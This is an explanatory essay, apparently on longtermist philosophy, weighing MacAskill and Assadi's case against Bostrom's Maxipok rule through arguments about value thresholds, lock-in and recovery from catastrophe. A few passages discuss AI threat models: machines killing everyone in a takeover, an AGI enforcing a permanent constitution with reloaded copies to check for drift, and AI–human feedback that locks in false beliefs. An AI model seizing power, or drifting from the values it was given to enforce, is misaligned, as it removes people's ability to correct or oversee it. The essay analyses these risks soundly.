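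A reader of the paper replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree as they share evidence, so their futures would look alike. People whose basic aim is to help chickens would have no such reason to agree with people whose basic aim is to help cows. The reader has a fair point about similarity, but the theorems behind it assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, and moral disagreements may well begin with different priors. People could also agree on something false, and their futures would then be similar but all poor.

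A commenter on Beckstead's post proposed a more specific mechanism, in which building advanced AI creates a very sharp threshold. In this view, if the builders made a system that reliably worked out what people would want on reflection, their own moral flaws would hardly matter, because the system could correct them. If they failed, small errors in the system's goals would grow until almost nothing of value remained. Beckstead answered that power might instead remain spread among many people and institutions, where changes could be more continuous.

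Competition could also lead civilisations to a worthless future. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some spend part of their resources on "hobbies", activities that we value but that do not help them compete, so minds without hobbies multiply faster. If property rights were almost perfect, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Without such rights, they could die out. He thought that preventing this might require a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. It could tax the other minds to support the hobbyists. MacAskill and Assadi think that future people would probably understand such pressures and cooperate to resist them, though cooperation across all of settled space is a large assumption.

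Convergence would create the kind of threshold Bostrom had in mind, and it is the only argument for Dichotomy on which a damaged civilisation repairs itself. But it requires nearly every civilisation above the threshold to converge on the same future, which the example of the dictator makes hard to believe. If some converged on a future worth 40% and others on one worth 90%, there would be two thresholds, and a catastrophe could push us below the higher one without coming close to being existential.

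### Is there a ceiling on value?

One could also defend Dichotomy by arguing that nearly any decent future is almost as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi describe a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and almost entirely free, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Most people would surely prefer a guarantee of this to a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That preference makes sense if there is a limit to how valuable a future can be.

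On one simple theory of this kind, the value of the world is tanh(*S*), where *S* is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. This function rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If we choose units so that the common-sense utopia has an *S* of 3, its value is 0.995. A future with a third as much wellbeing is worth 0.76, and one with ten times as much is worth almost exactly 1. From the common-sense utopia upwards, futures with very different amounts of wellbeing would therefore have nearly the same value.

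The ceiling is hard to set because it must be low enough that most futures in which humanity survives come near it, but high enough that the world is not near it already. If the world were already near it, little would depend on the distant future. Theories with such a ceiling also make the value of what we do depend on how much wellbeing existed in ancient Egypt or exists on distant planets, which seems irrelevant.

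MacAskill and Assadi add that, if alien civilisations are numerous, we can change the total by only a small proportion, and a curve is nearly straight over a small range. Doubling our contribution would then nearly double the difference we make, and the crowding near the top would disappear. This objection works against some theories with a ceiling but not others, depending on the curve. Suppose aliens contribute 100 units and we contribute either 1 or 3. If value is *S*/(1 + *S*), the larger contribution makes 2.9 times as much difference as the smaller. With tanh, MacAskill and Assadi's own example, it makes only 1.15 times as much, and that ratio stays about the same however many aliens there are.

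The problem of suffering is more serious. If all the resources of the solar system supported beings who lived long lives in agony, ten times as many such beings would seem far worse, perhaps ten times as bad. So there appears to be no limit to how bad the future could be, even if there is a limit to how good it could be. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a common-sense utopia on the scale of one system is near the upper limit, filling them all with agony would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gave that outcome a probability above 1 in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation and would want to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

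One reader doubted that the far future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people whose lives were that bad could end them. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. But very large numbers of farmed animals already cannot choose to end their lives, and digital minds might not be able to either. His point lowers the probability of the worst futures, but hardly to 1 in 10²².

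For someone who believes in both a ceiling and a floor, the threshold would lie very close to extinction. A population of fifty million farmers that never regained industry but lasted a million years would have as many years of life in total as 500 years of the common-sense utopia. If a few centuries of utopia come near the ceiling, the farmers might too, provided their lives went well. Permanent collapse would then lose much less value than extinction, and Parfit's jump would come where he put it. Few people who worry about the long-term future hold this view, because it gives little reason to care whether civilisation ever reaches other stars.

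### Are the best futures far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true because almost everything falls far short of the best. MacAskill and Assadi use the name *valorium* for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If only happiness matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that aimed at valorium would have a future so enormously good that any other civilisation's future would be close to worthless in comparison.

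To make this testable, they compare two averages. The first covers uses of resources at least 90% as efficient as the best likely use. The second covers uses that do some good but fall clearly short of the top 0.1%. They say the *extremity of the best* holds if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first. It is not enough that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors makes working cars even though nearly all arrangements of metal would fail to be one, because its engineers don't choose at random.

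The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic fits. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of a thousand requires ten doublings. Experiments on the senses are also evidence against such large differences, since perceived brightness or loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. That pattern could hold within each kind of experience even if the kinds differed enormously, as holding a newborn child differs from eating ice cream.

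They also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as your own best. Many people would choose the ten years, but they may be failing to imagine how good the best possible experience would be. Humans did not evolve to be happy, and natural selection favored intense pain more than intense joy, because an animal can lose its life in a minute but can gain nothing comparable in that time. Other minds might have joys as extreme as our worst agonies. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

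Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They think that even a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could lose most of its value through a single flaw. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy. People might own digital minds, or give them the vote, be outnumbered, and lose everything distinctively human. Future people might fill the world with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also mattered, or pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss mattered. They suggest thinking of the future's value as several factors multiplied together, so that high scores on the others cannot make up for a very low score on one.

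Whether multiplication creates a threshold depends on how much damage each flaw does. The table uses invented numbers for a civilisation that faces four such choices and has a 50% chance of getting each one wrong.

| Choices wrong | Probability | Value if each mistake costs half | Value if each mistake costs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 0.01% |
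| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.000001% |

If each mistake halves the value of the future, most futures fall well short of the best, but there is no gap between low and high values. If each mistake removes 99% of the value, there is such a gap, and Dichotomy is true. So even if few futures come close to the best, value may not have a threshold.

Where this kind of threshold exists, it lies near the top of the range of possible futures. Even a peaceful, prosperous civilisation that made one serious mistake would fall below it, as extinction does. Extinction would then be little worse than most kinds of survival, except that survivors still have a chance of getting everything right. A catastrophe would matter in proportion to how much it reduced that chance, whether it killed 80% of people or nobody.

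### What if different groups control the future?

So far we have assumed that one civilisation makes the same choice everywhere. MacAskill and Assadi point out that different groups could instead divide the available resources, perhaps as separate territories in space. If groups with 30% of the resources produced valorium and the rest produced almost nothing, the future would be worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. Individuals might also divide their own budgets between moral aims and everything else. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, acknowledges that trade could later change what happens in each territory.

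This weakens the case for Dichotomy from valorium, and also the case from convergence, since some groups might stay outside the basin. It weakens the case from a ceiling less, because a small share of the resources might be enough to get close to the ceiling. But if the other groups created suffering and there was no floor, the total value could be anything from fairly good to terrible.

The same reader who doubted the worst futures thought division could support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of using its share well, independently of the others, and otherwise wastes it. With two equal groups, the future has a 49% chance of being worth nothing, a 42% chance of being worth half the best possible value, and a 9% chance of being worth all of it. With a million groups, the future is almost always worth between 29.8% and 30.2% of the best possible value.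 Surviving futures would then be nearly identical in value, and the main thing we could change would be whether civilisation survived until the division.

The weak point is the assumption that the groups are independent, as it was for scattered survivors. A million groups that came from one society would share much of its culture and law. If better moral education before the division raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, the value of the whole cluster would rise by a tenth, as much as if the chance of survival rose from 90% to 99%. Having many groups makes the average predictable, but earlier events can still change it. The reader's argument works only if nobody can influence what the groups have in common.

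### Averaging over what we don't know

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be confident about any of this, and even modest doubt about Dichotomy gives substantial probability to intermediate values. Suppose someone is 70% sure that every future is worth either nothing or 100%, and spreads the remaining 30% evenly across the values in between. They should then give a 24% probability to futures worth between 10% and 90%.

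However, what we should do depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities, and the stakes might be higher if Dichotomy is true. Suppose an ordinary use of resources is worth 1 on every theory, and we think there is a 90% chance that the best use is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth 1,000. These possibilities contribute 9 and 100 to the best use's expected value, so the less likely one contributes 92% of the total. Someone who reasoned this way would act almost as though the extreme theory were certain.

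MacAskill and Assadi answer that, on this reasoning, expected value would keep growing as the theories became more extreme. A 1% chance that the best use is worth 100,000 would contribute 1,000, and a 0.01% chance that it is worth ten billion would contribute a million. They also point out that other ways of comparing moral theories, such as treating the best possible outcome as equally good on all of them, give extreme theories no extra weight. Since philosophers have not agreed on a method, the safest conclusion is that uncertainty weakens Dichotomy considerably without refuting it.

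Averaging could also hide a real threshold of value, just as it hid the threshold for survival when nobody knew how fragile each group was. We should then treat a small improvement as a small increase in the chance of crossing the value threshold.

### Is Maxipok still a good rule of thumb?

One reader thought that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked something stronger than Bostrom's rule, Maxipok. In the version they test, any action that is near the best overall, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, must also be near the best on existential impact. For example, an action that scores at least 90% of the maximum overall must score at least 88% of the maximum on existential impact. Bostrom had called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. The reader said that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that we should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other rules.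 On this view, replacing Maxipok would require practical guidance for finding something better, which a few cases where it fails would not provide.

Another reader thought Maxipok was easier to cooperate on. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid ending the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should become permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a focus on *grand challenges*, events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital minds, the division of space and the design of any world government. The list is much broader than Maxipok's, and people could disagree about whether work on many of its items would do good or harm. Someone who campaigned for legal rights for AI systems, for instance, might be preventing a moral disaster or causing one. Preventing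 extinction is rarely so ambiguous, which is a good reason to keep Maxipok as a default, though not a good reason to follow it when a safety measure would itself damage the future, as the world government does.

The same critic of the strong version proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could become locked in and would predictably move us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would therefore be existential catastrophes even on Greaves's stricter cut-off. Exceptions are possible but would be uncommon. One example is a universe permanently divided between a civilisation that uses its half well and another that wastes it.

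This version is much more plausible, and it makes the practical disagreement smaller. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would usually count as reducing existential risk, so followers of Maxipok and MacAskill and Assadi could fund the same work. But "most" refers to the number of possible lock-ins, and their total cost also depends on how likely each one is. A lock-in that costs 95% of the future and has a 1% chance of happening is no worse in expectation than one that costs 5% and has a 19% chance. If the mild kind were common, Maxipok would miss a large part of the loss, just as an exclusive focus on extinction could miss the loss from survivable catastrophes. (All of this assumes that mild losses last, which some people doubt.)

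The weaker form also requires a reason why a typical lock-in would lose so much value. The best candidates are valorium and moral mistakes that each destroy nearly all value. Both are possible, but there is little evidence for either. The value of surviving futures seems more likely than not to vary a good deal between the extremes, though someone confident that the best futures are thousands of times better than ordinary good ones can reasonably disagree.

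### Looking for the gap

Researchers could test for a gap in people's considered judgements. They could describe twenty possible futures in detail, including some with one serious flaw, to people from different moral traditions. For each future, they could ask for the lowest chance of the best future that people would accept in exchange, if the alternative outcome were extinction. If the answers bunched below 10% and above 90%, at least those people's values would support Dichotomy. The answers would be more informative after long discussion, since few people have practice in comparing such futures.

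Convergence is harder to study, but one experiment could have separate groups spend months on the same moral questions with the same evidence. If the members of each group came to agree but the groups reached different conclusions, that would suggest several basins. Agreement between the groups would be encouraging, although participants in an experiment have much less to lose by changing their minds than a dictator does.

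Assessing the weaker form requires a list of specific lock-ins, such as a constitution for a world government, a law on the ownership of digital minds and a treaty dividing up the solar system. For each, forecasters could estimate the chance that it becomes permanent in a bad form, and philosophers with different views could estimate how much of the future's value would then be lost. Maxipok would be a good guide in practice if nearly all of the expected loss came from lock-ins that destroyed more than 90% of that value. If half came from lock-ins that destroyed between 5% and 50%, people who followed Maxipok would be ignoring that half.

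## Do partial losses of value heal, persist or grow?

In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If that government fell after three centuries and had no lasting effects, the loss would be trivial compared with the value of a billion-year future. How much a partial loss of value matters therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts.

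Populations tend to recover from losses. When land is plentiful and most children survive, the population grows without anyone planning it, although low birth rates can prevent this. A society that has become crueller or more ignorant has no similar tendency to recover. Critics, rival countries or a new generation may correct its faults, but they can fail, and a government can silence its critics.

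Suppose a civilisation expects a billion equally valuable years, and an event makes the first year 5% less valuable. The table gives the total loss in three invented cases.

| What happens to the yearly loss | Total loss, in years of full value | Share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| It halves every 500 years | 36 | 0.000004% |
| It stays at 5% | 50 million | 5% |
| It doubles every 500 years until nothing is left | Nearly a billion | Nearly 100% |

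In the last case, the loss is complete after about 2,200 years. The rows differ so much that even someone who is 99% sure a loss will fade should worry mainly about the 1% chance that it won't. A 1% chance of a permanent 5% loss is an expected loss of 500,000 years of value, about 14,000 times as large as the loss that fades.

### The washing-out argument

People sometimes defend Maxipok by saying that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. On this view, the expected effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral beliefs fade over the long run, however momentous they seem at the time. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this *persistence scepticism*.

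The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of it in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that even if we could guess that an action was more likely to do good than harm in a billion years, its chance of doing good would be negligible because probabilities compound over time. For example, if later events had a 1% chance of erasing an action's effects in each century, the effects would almost certainly be gone after 100,000 years. Like the calculation about the recovery of industry, this one works only if the chance of change is the same in every century and independent of what happened in the others.

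Schwitzgebel also doubts that we can tell which actions would help. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of causing extinction but frightens any survivors into being more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses this example to argue that anyone can invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it, and that we have no good way to check which story is right.

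Greaves and MacAskill reply to the washing-out argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They accept that the effects of many actions wash out, in the sense that we can't expect one choice to turn out better than another in the far future, though the actual effects may still be enormous. But they describe an exception involving *persistent states*, which are conditions the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world could soon settle into either of two such states, and one is better, raising the chance of the better one has an effect that does not quickly fade. Extinction is their clearest example, but the definition is not limited to extinction.

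MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence scepticism would not support Maxipok even if it were true. A permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, but a sceptic has to expect dictatorships to fade like everything else, and so should care only about whether civilisation survives. That would remove the usual long-term reason for preventing an AI takeover, because machines that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling their civilisation worse than ours means predicting the value of a future in which civilisation survives. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future. A sceptic could fairly reply that machines would differ from us far more than Americans differ from Chinese people,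 but that would mean giving up the claim that only survival has predictable effects.

The effects of extinction might also fade, since MacAskill thinks another species would probably replace us if most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Anyone who expected these replacements to be as good as we are should value preventing extinction about 75% less. A permanent loss of 5% of the future's value would then be a fifth as bad as extinction instead of a twentieth.

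### How a loss could become permanent

No empire or creed has stayed the same for long, so history gives little reason to expect permanence. MacAskill replies that societies could still settle into a permanent state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their aims. New inventions and foreign rivals have also upset rulers' plans. MacAskill thinks technology could remove all of these causes of change.

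His main example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he describes how a dominant government could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI power over the police and army, perhaps by building every military robot to obey the constitution. Storing copies of the AGI in many places would protect the system from accidents. The government could also periodically reload the original to check whether the working copies had drifted, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.

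Technology could also make rulers, and the preferences of the people they govern, more permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers who could design their citizens' preferences would not need a secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even in a free society, parents who could choose their children's moral beliefs might mistakenly end the turnover between generations that may have driven much of our moral progress.

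Space settlement could make a division of power permanent even if nobody wanted that. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light-years away and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever first claimed the stars might then keep them. The most powerful groups at the time would gain most if claims were first come, first served, and the richest would gain most if governments held an auction. Later trade could change the result, but it would start from the original shares.

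MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement, and every mechanism they describe needs technology that nobody has built. Defenders of star systems might eventually lose their advantage, as defenders of castles and trenches did when attackers found better weapons. Making an AGI faithfully enforce a complicated constitution may also be extremely hard, though a system that failed to do so could still entrench some other goal. Even a modest probability of lasting losses makes these mechanisms important. If a 5% loss has a 10% chance of lasting for most of the future, the expected loss is about 0.5%, the same as from a 0.5% risk of extinction.

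### Could a lock-in come undone?

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed. As it learned about the world, it could change its views about how to reach its goals, and also its understanding of the concepts that define them. For instance, an AGI that had to protect "persons" would eventually have to decide whether a digital mind was still one person after splitting into a thousand copies. Reloading the original AGI would not fully solve this problem, because it could not judge the case without learning about such minds, and learning about them might make its values drift as those of the working copies had.

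The same reader noted that rational agents sometimes act at random, for example to stop an opponent from predicting them, and that chance behaviour might eventually break a lock-in. Even a very small yearly chance of failure matters over a billion years. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year lasts a million years on average, which is 0.1% of a billion-year future. To have an even chance of lasting the full billion years, it would need a yearly chance of failing of about 1 in 1.4 billion.

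Careful designers could perhaps achieve this. If five copies of an AGI had to approve any change, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving one in a given year, all five would do so about once in 10 billion years. But identical copies would probably make the same mistakes, so their errors would not be independent. Even if a lock-in ended, things might not improve, because a society that escaped one bad government could fall under another.

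Economists have found evidence that the effects of historical events can last for centuries. Melissa Dell found that districts of Peru where Spain had imposed forced labour were still poorer about two centuries after the system ended. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that murdered their Jewish residents during the Black Death saw more antisemitic violence in the 1920s. The link was weaker in towns with a history of long-distance trade, which suggests that contact with outsiders can help to correct bad values.

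These studies are good evidence that harm can outlast its cause by many generations, but much weaker evidence that it can be permanent. A difference that halved every 600 years would still be easy to detect after six centuries, but after 10,000 years only about a hundred-thousandth of it would remain. Researchers also tend to look for persistence where they expect to find it, and neighbouring places are alike in so many ways that a chance pattern on a map can look like the effect of an old event. Most importantly, the studies compare one place with another, and there is no second world to compare ours with, so they can't show whether the world as a whole has recovered.

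### When a small loss feeds on itself

A loss of value can grow if it weakens whatever would have corrected it. A government that closes one newspaper faces less criticism when it closes the next. MacAskill argues that a world dictator would face no foreign competition and no pressure to justify their values in open debate. He adds that people who seek such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

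He also describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. A hypothetical regime with a 10% chance of falling each decade has about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 10% chance instead applied to periods that started at a decade and doubled in length each time, the regime would have a 6% chance of lasting a billion years. A dictatorship could therefore become permanent even if its leaders had no way to make it permanent at the start.

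A small lead in wealth could also grow. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts 10% richer stays 10% richer. But suppose a country twice as rich grows at twice the percentage rate. By the time the poorer country has grown tenfold, the richer one has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as rich. MacAskill expects AI to cause this kind of accelerating growth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company that seized resources in space might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could come to dominate the others without fighting them.

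The evidence that small losses grow in this way is thin. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a formal model, but it is about false beliefs. In the model, people and AI systems learn from one another, so an error can return to its source and be mistaken for new evidence. The outcome depends on (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, where *N* is the number of agents and the two *λ*s measure how much people trust AI and how much AI trusts people. The group's beliefs moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1. This is a true threshold, because a small increase in trust reverses the outcome. But the result shows only that a threshold follows from the model's assumptions, and real people might stop trusting an AI system whose predictions kept failing.

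Some political losses heal, while others persist or grow. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only while the state and the rest of society are about equally strong. A state that becomes too strong can weaken the groups that restrain it, and so become stronger still. But they also describe countries that later regained the balance. The effects of religious persecution have varied too. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 people and helped to wipe out Catharism, a Christian sect, across Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, yet within a few years of her death her sister Elizabeth had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Mary's policy failed because she died, and MacAskill fears that technology will remove death and other limits on rulers.

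Nobody has shown that a 5% loss of value tends to become a 50% loss. Small gains might also lead to further gains, for example if a free press exposed corruption and so made the next election fairer. Still, some precautions require little sacrifice. MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Both would give people longer to correct mistakes, whichever way values tend to drift.

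### Would survivors rebuild with worse values?

Survivors of mass death might rebuild their population and industry but not recover the values people held before. In his GiveWell post, Beckstead worried that a catastrophe might hit open societies hardest, or leave authoritarian ones relatively stronger. He also suggested that social progress might depend on scientific culture, in which case a disaster that ended scientific culture could end social progress too.

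Pinsent's *Population After a Catastrophe* raises a similar worry based on birth rates. If people still prefer small families, a world that regains its population must have changed in some way. Hungary spent heavily on incentives but raised its fertility only from 1.2 to 1.6 children per woman, so a government that did much better might need far more power over its citizens. Religious groups with large families, such as the Hutterites and the Haredi, usually have strict views about women's roles. Long poverty or civil conflict could also keep birth rates high.

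These are reasons to expect different values, but not necessarily worse ones. Pinsent himself says that birth rates might rise because survivors felt a shared responsibility for restoring civilisation, or because machines did most of the work and left people more time for children. Israel has unusually high fertility for a rich country, and it is not a dictatorship. Geography might also favour open societies. Australia and New Zealand, where Rodriguez thought farming could continue through a nuclear winter, are democracies.

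The size and sign of *w* depend on how our own prospects compare with those of a rebuilt civilisation. Suppose that our future, if we avoid catastrophe, is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the top of MacAskill's range. If a rebuilt civilisation could expect 8%, *w* would be 20%, and if it could expect 12%, *w* would be −20%. Someone who thinks our values are unusually good by historical standards, as Beckstead does, should expect a large shock to bring them closer to average, while someone who thinks they are already about average should expect it to make them neither better nor worse.

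MacAskill also notes that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably already badly coordinated. The same would be true of a world that had let a collapse happen. Some of the causes of its poor prospects would then predate the catastrophe, and their effects should not count towards *w*.

The depth of the collapse also affects how much of the damage lasts. Suppose that a catastrophe damages people's values, that the damage halves every 300 years, and that advanced AI will eventually lock in whatever values then exist. If AI is 50 years away, 89% of the damage becomes permanent. If the collapse was so deep that AI is 1,000 years away, only 10% does. A catastrophe that killed fewer people could therefore do more lasting harm to values if it left the survivors close to technologies that could entrench the damage. The Second World War killed only a few per cent of humanity, but as Beckstead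 pointed out, a worse ending could have set back social progress for a long time.

The calculation assumes that values return to where they were. Over a thousand years of poverty, they might instead return to what was normal before the modern era, when slavery was common and few people could vote. On balance, Beckstead's worry seems justified, because toleration and democracy are recent and we don't know what sustains them. But we are uncertain enough that a good estimate of *w* should include some chance that the survivors would do better than we have.

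### A 5% loss compared with a survivable disaster

Imagine a disaster that kills 90% of humanity. Suppose that the survivors have a 0.1% chance of later extinction and a 2% chance of permanent collapse, and that if they recover, their future is worth 1% less than ours would have been. They therefore have a 97.9% chance of recovery. The expected loss is

0.1% + 2% + (97.9% × 1%) ≈ 3.1%

A peaceful change of government that permanently made the future 5% less valuable would cost more than this, even though it killed nobody.

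The result depends heavily on how permanent the change is. If the change might fade and leave almost no long-term loss, it must have at least a 62% chance of lasting to be worse than the disaster. The result also depends on the survivors' values. If their future after recovery were 3% less valuable instead of 1%, the two losses would be about equal. If it were 5% less valuable, the loss from the disaster would be 7%.

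A small chance that a loss will grow can matter more than a much larger chance that it will fade or persist. Suppose the loss from the change of government has a 35% chance of fading, a 60% chance of persisting at 5% of all value, and a 5% chance of growing until almost nothing of value is left. The expected loss is then about 8%, with 3% from persistence and about 5% from growth. The disaster's damage to values might grow too, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of the chance of growth for both events.

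None of these figures includes the 7.2 billion people the disaster would kill. For anyone who gives their deaths substantial weight alongside the value of the distant future, the disaster could easily be the worse event.
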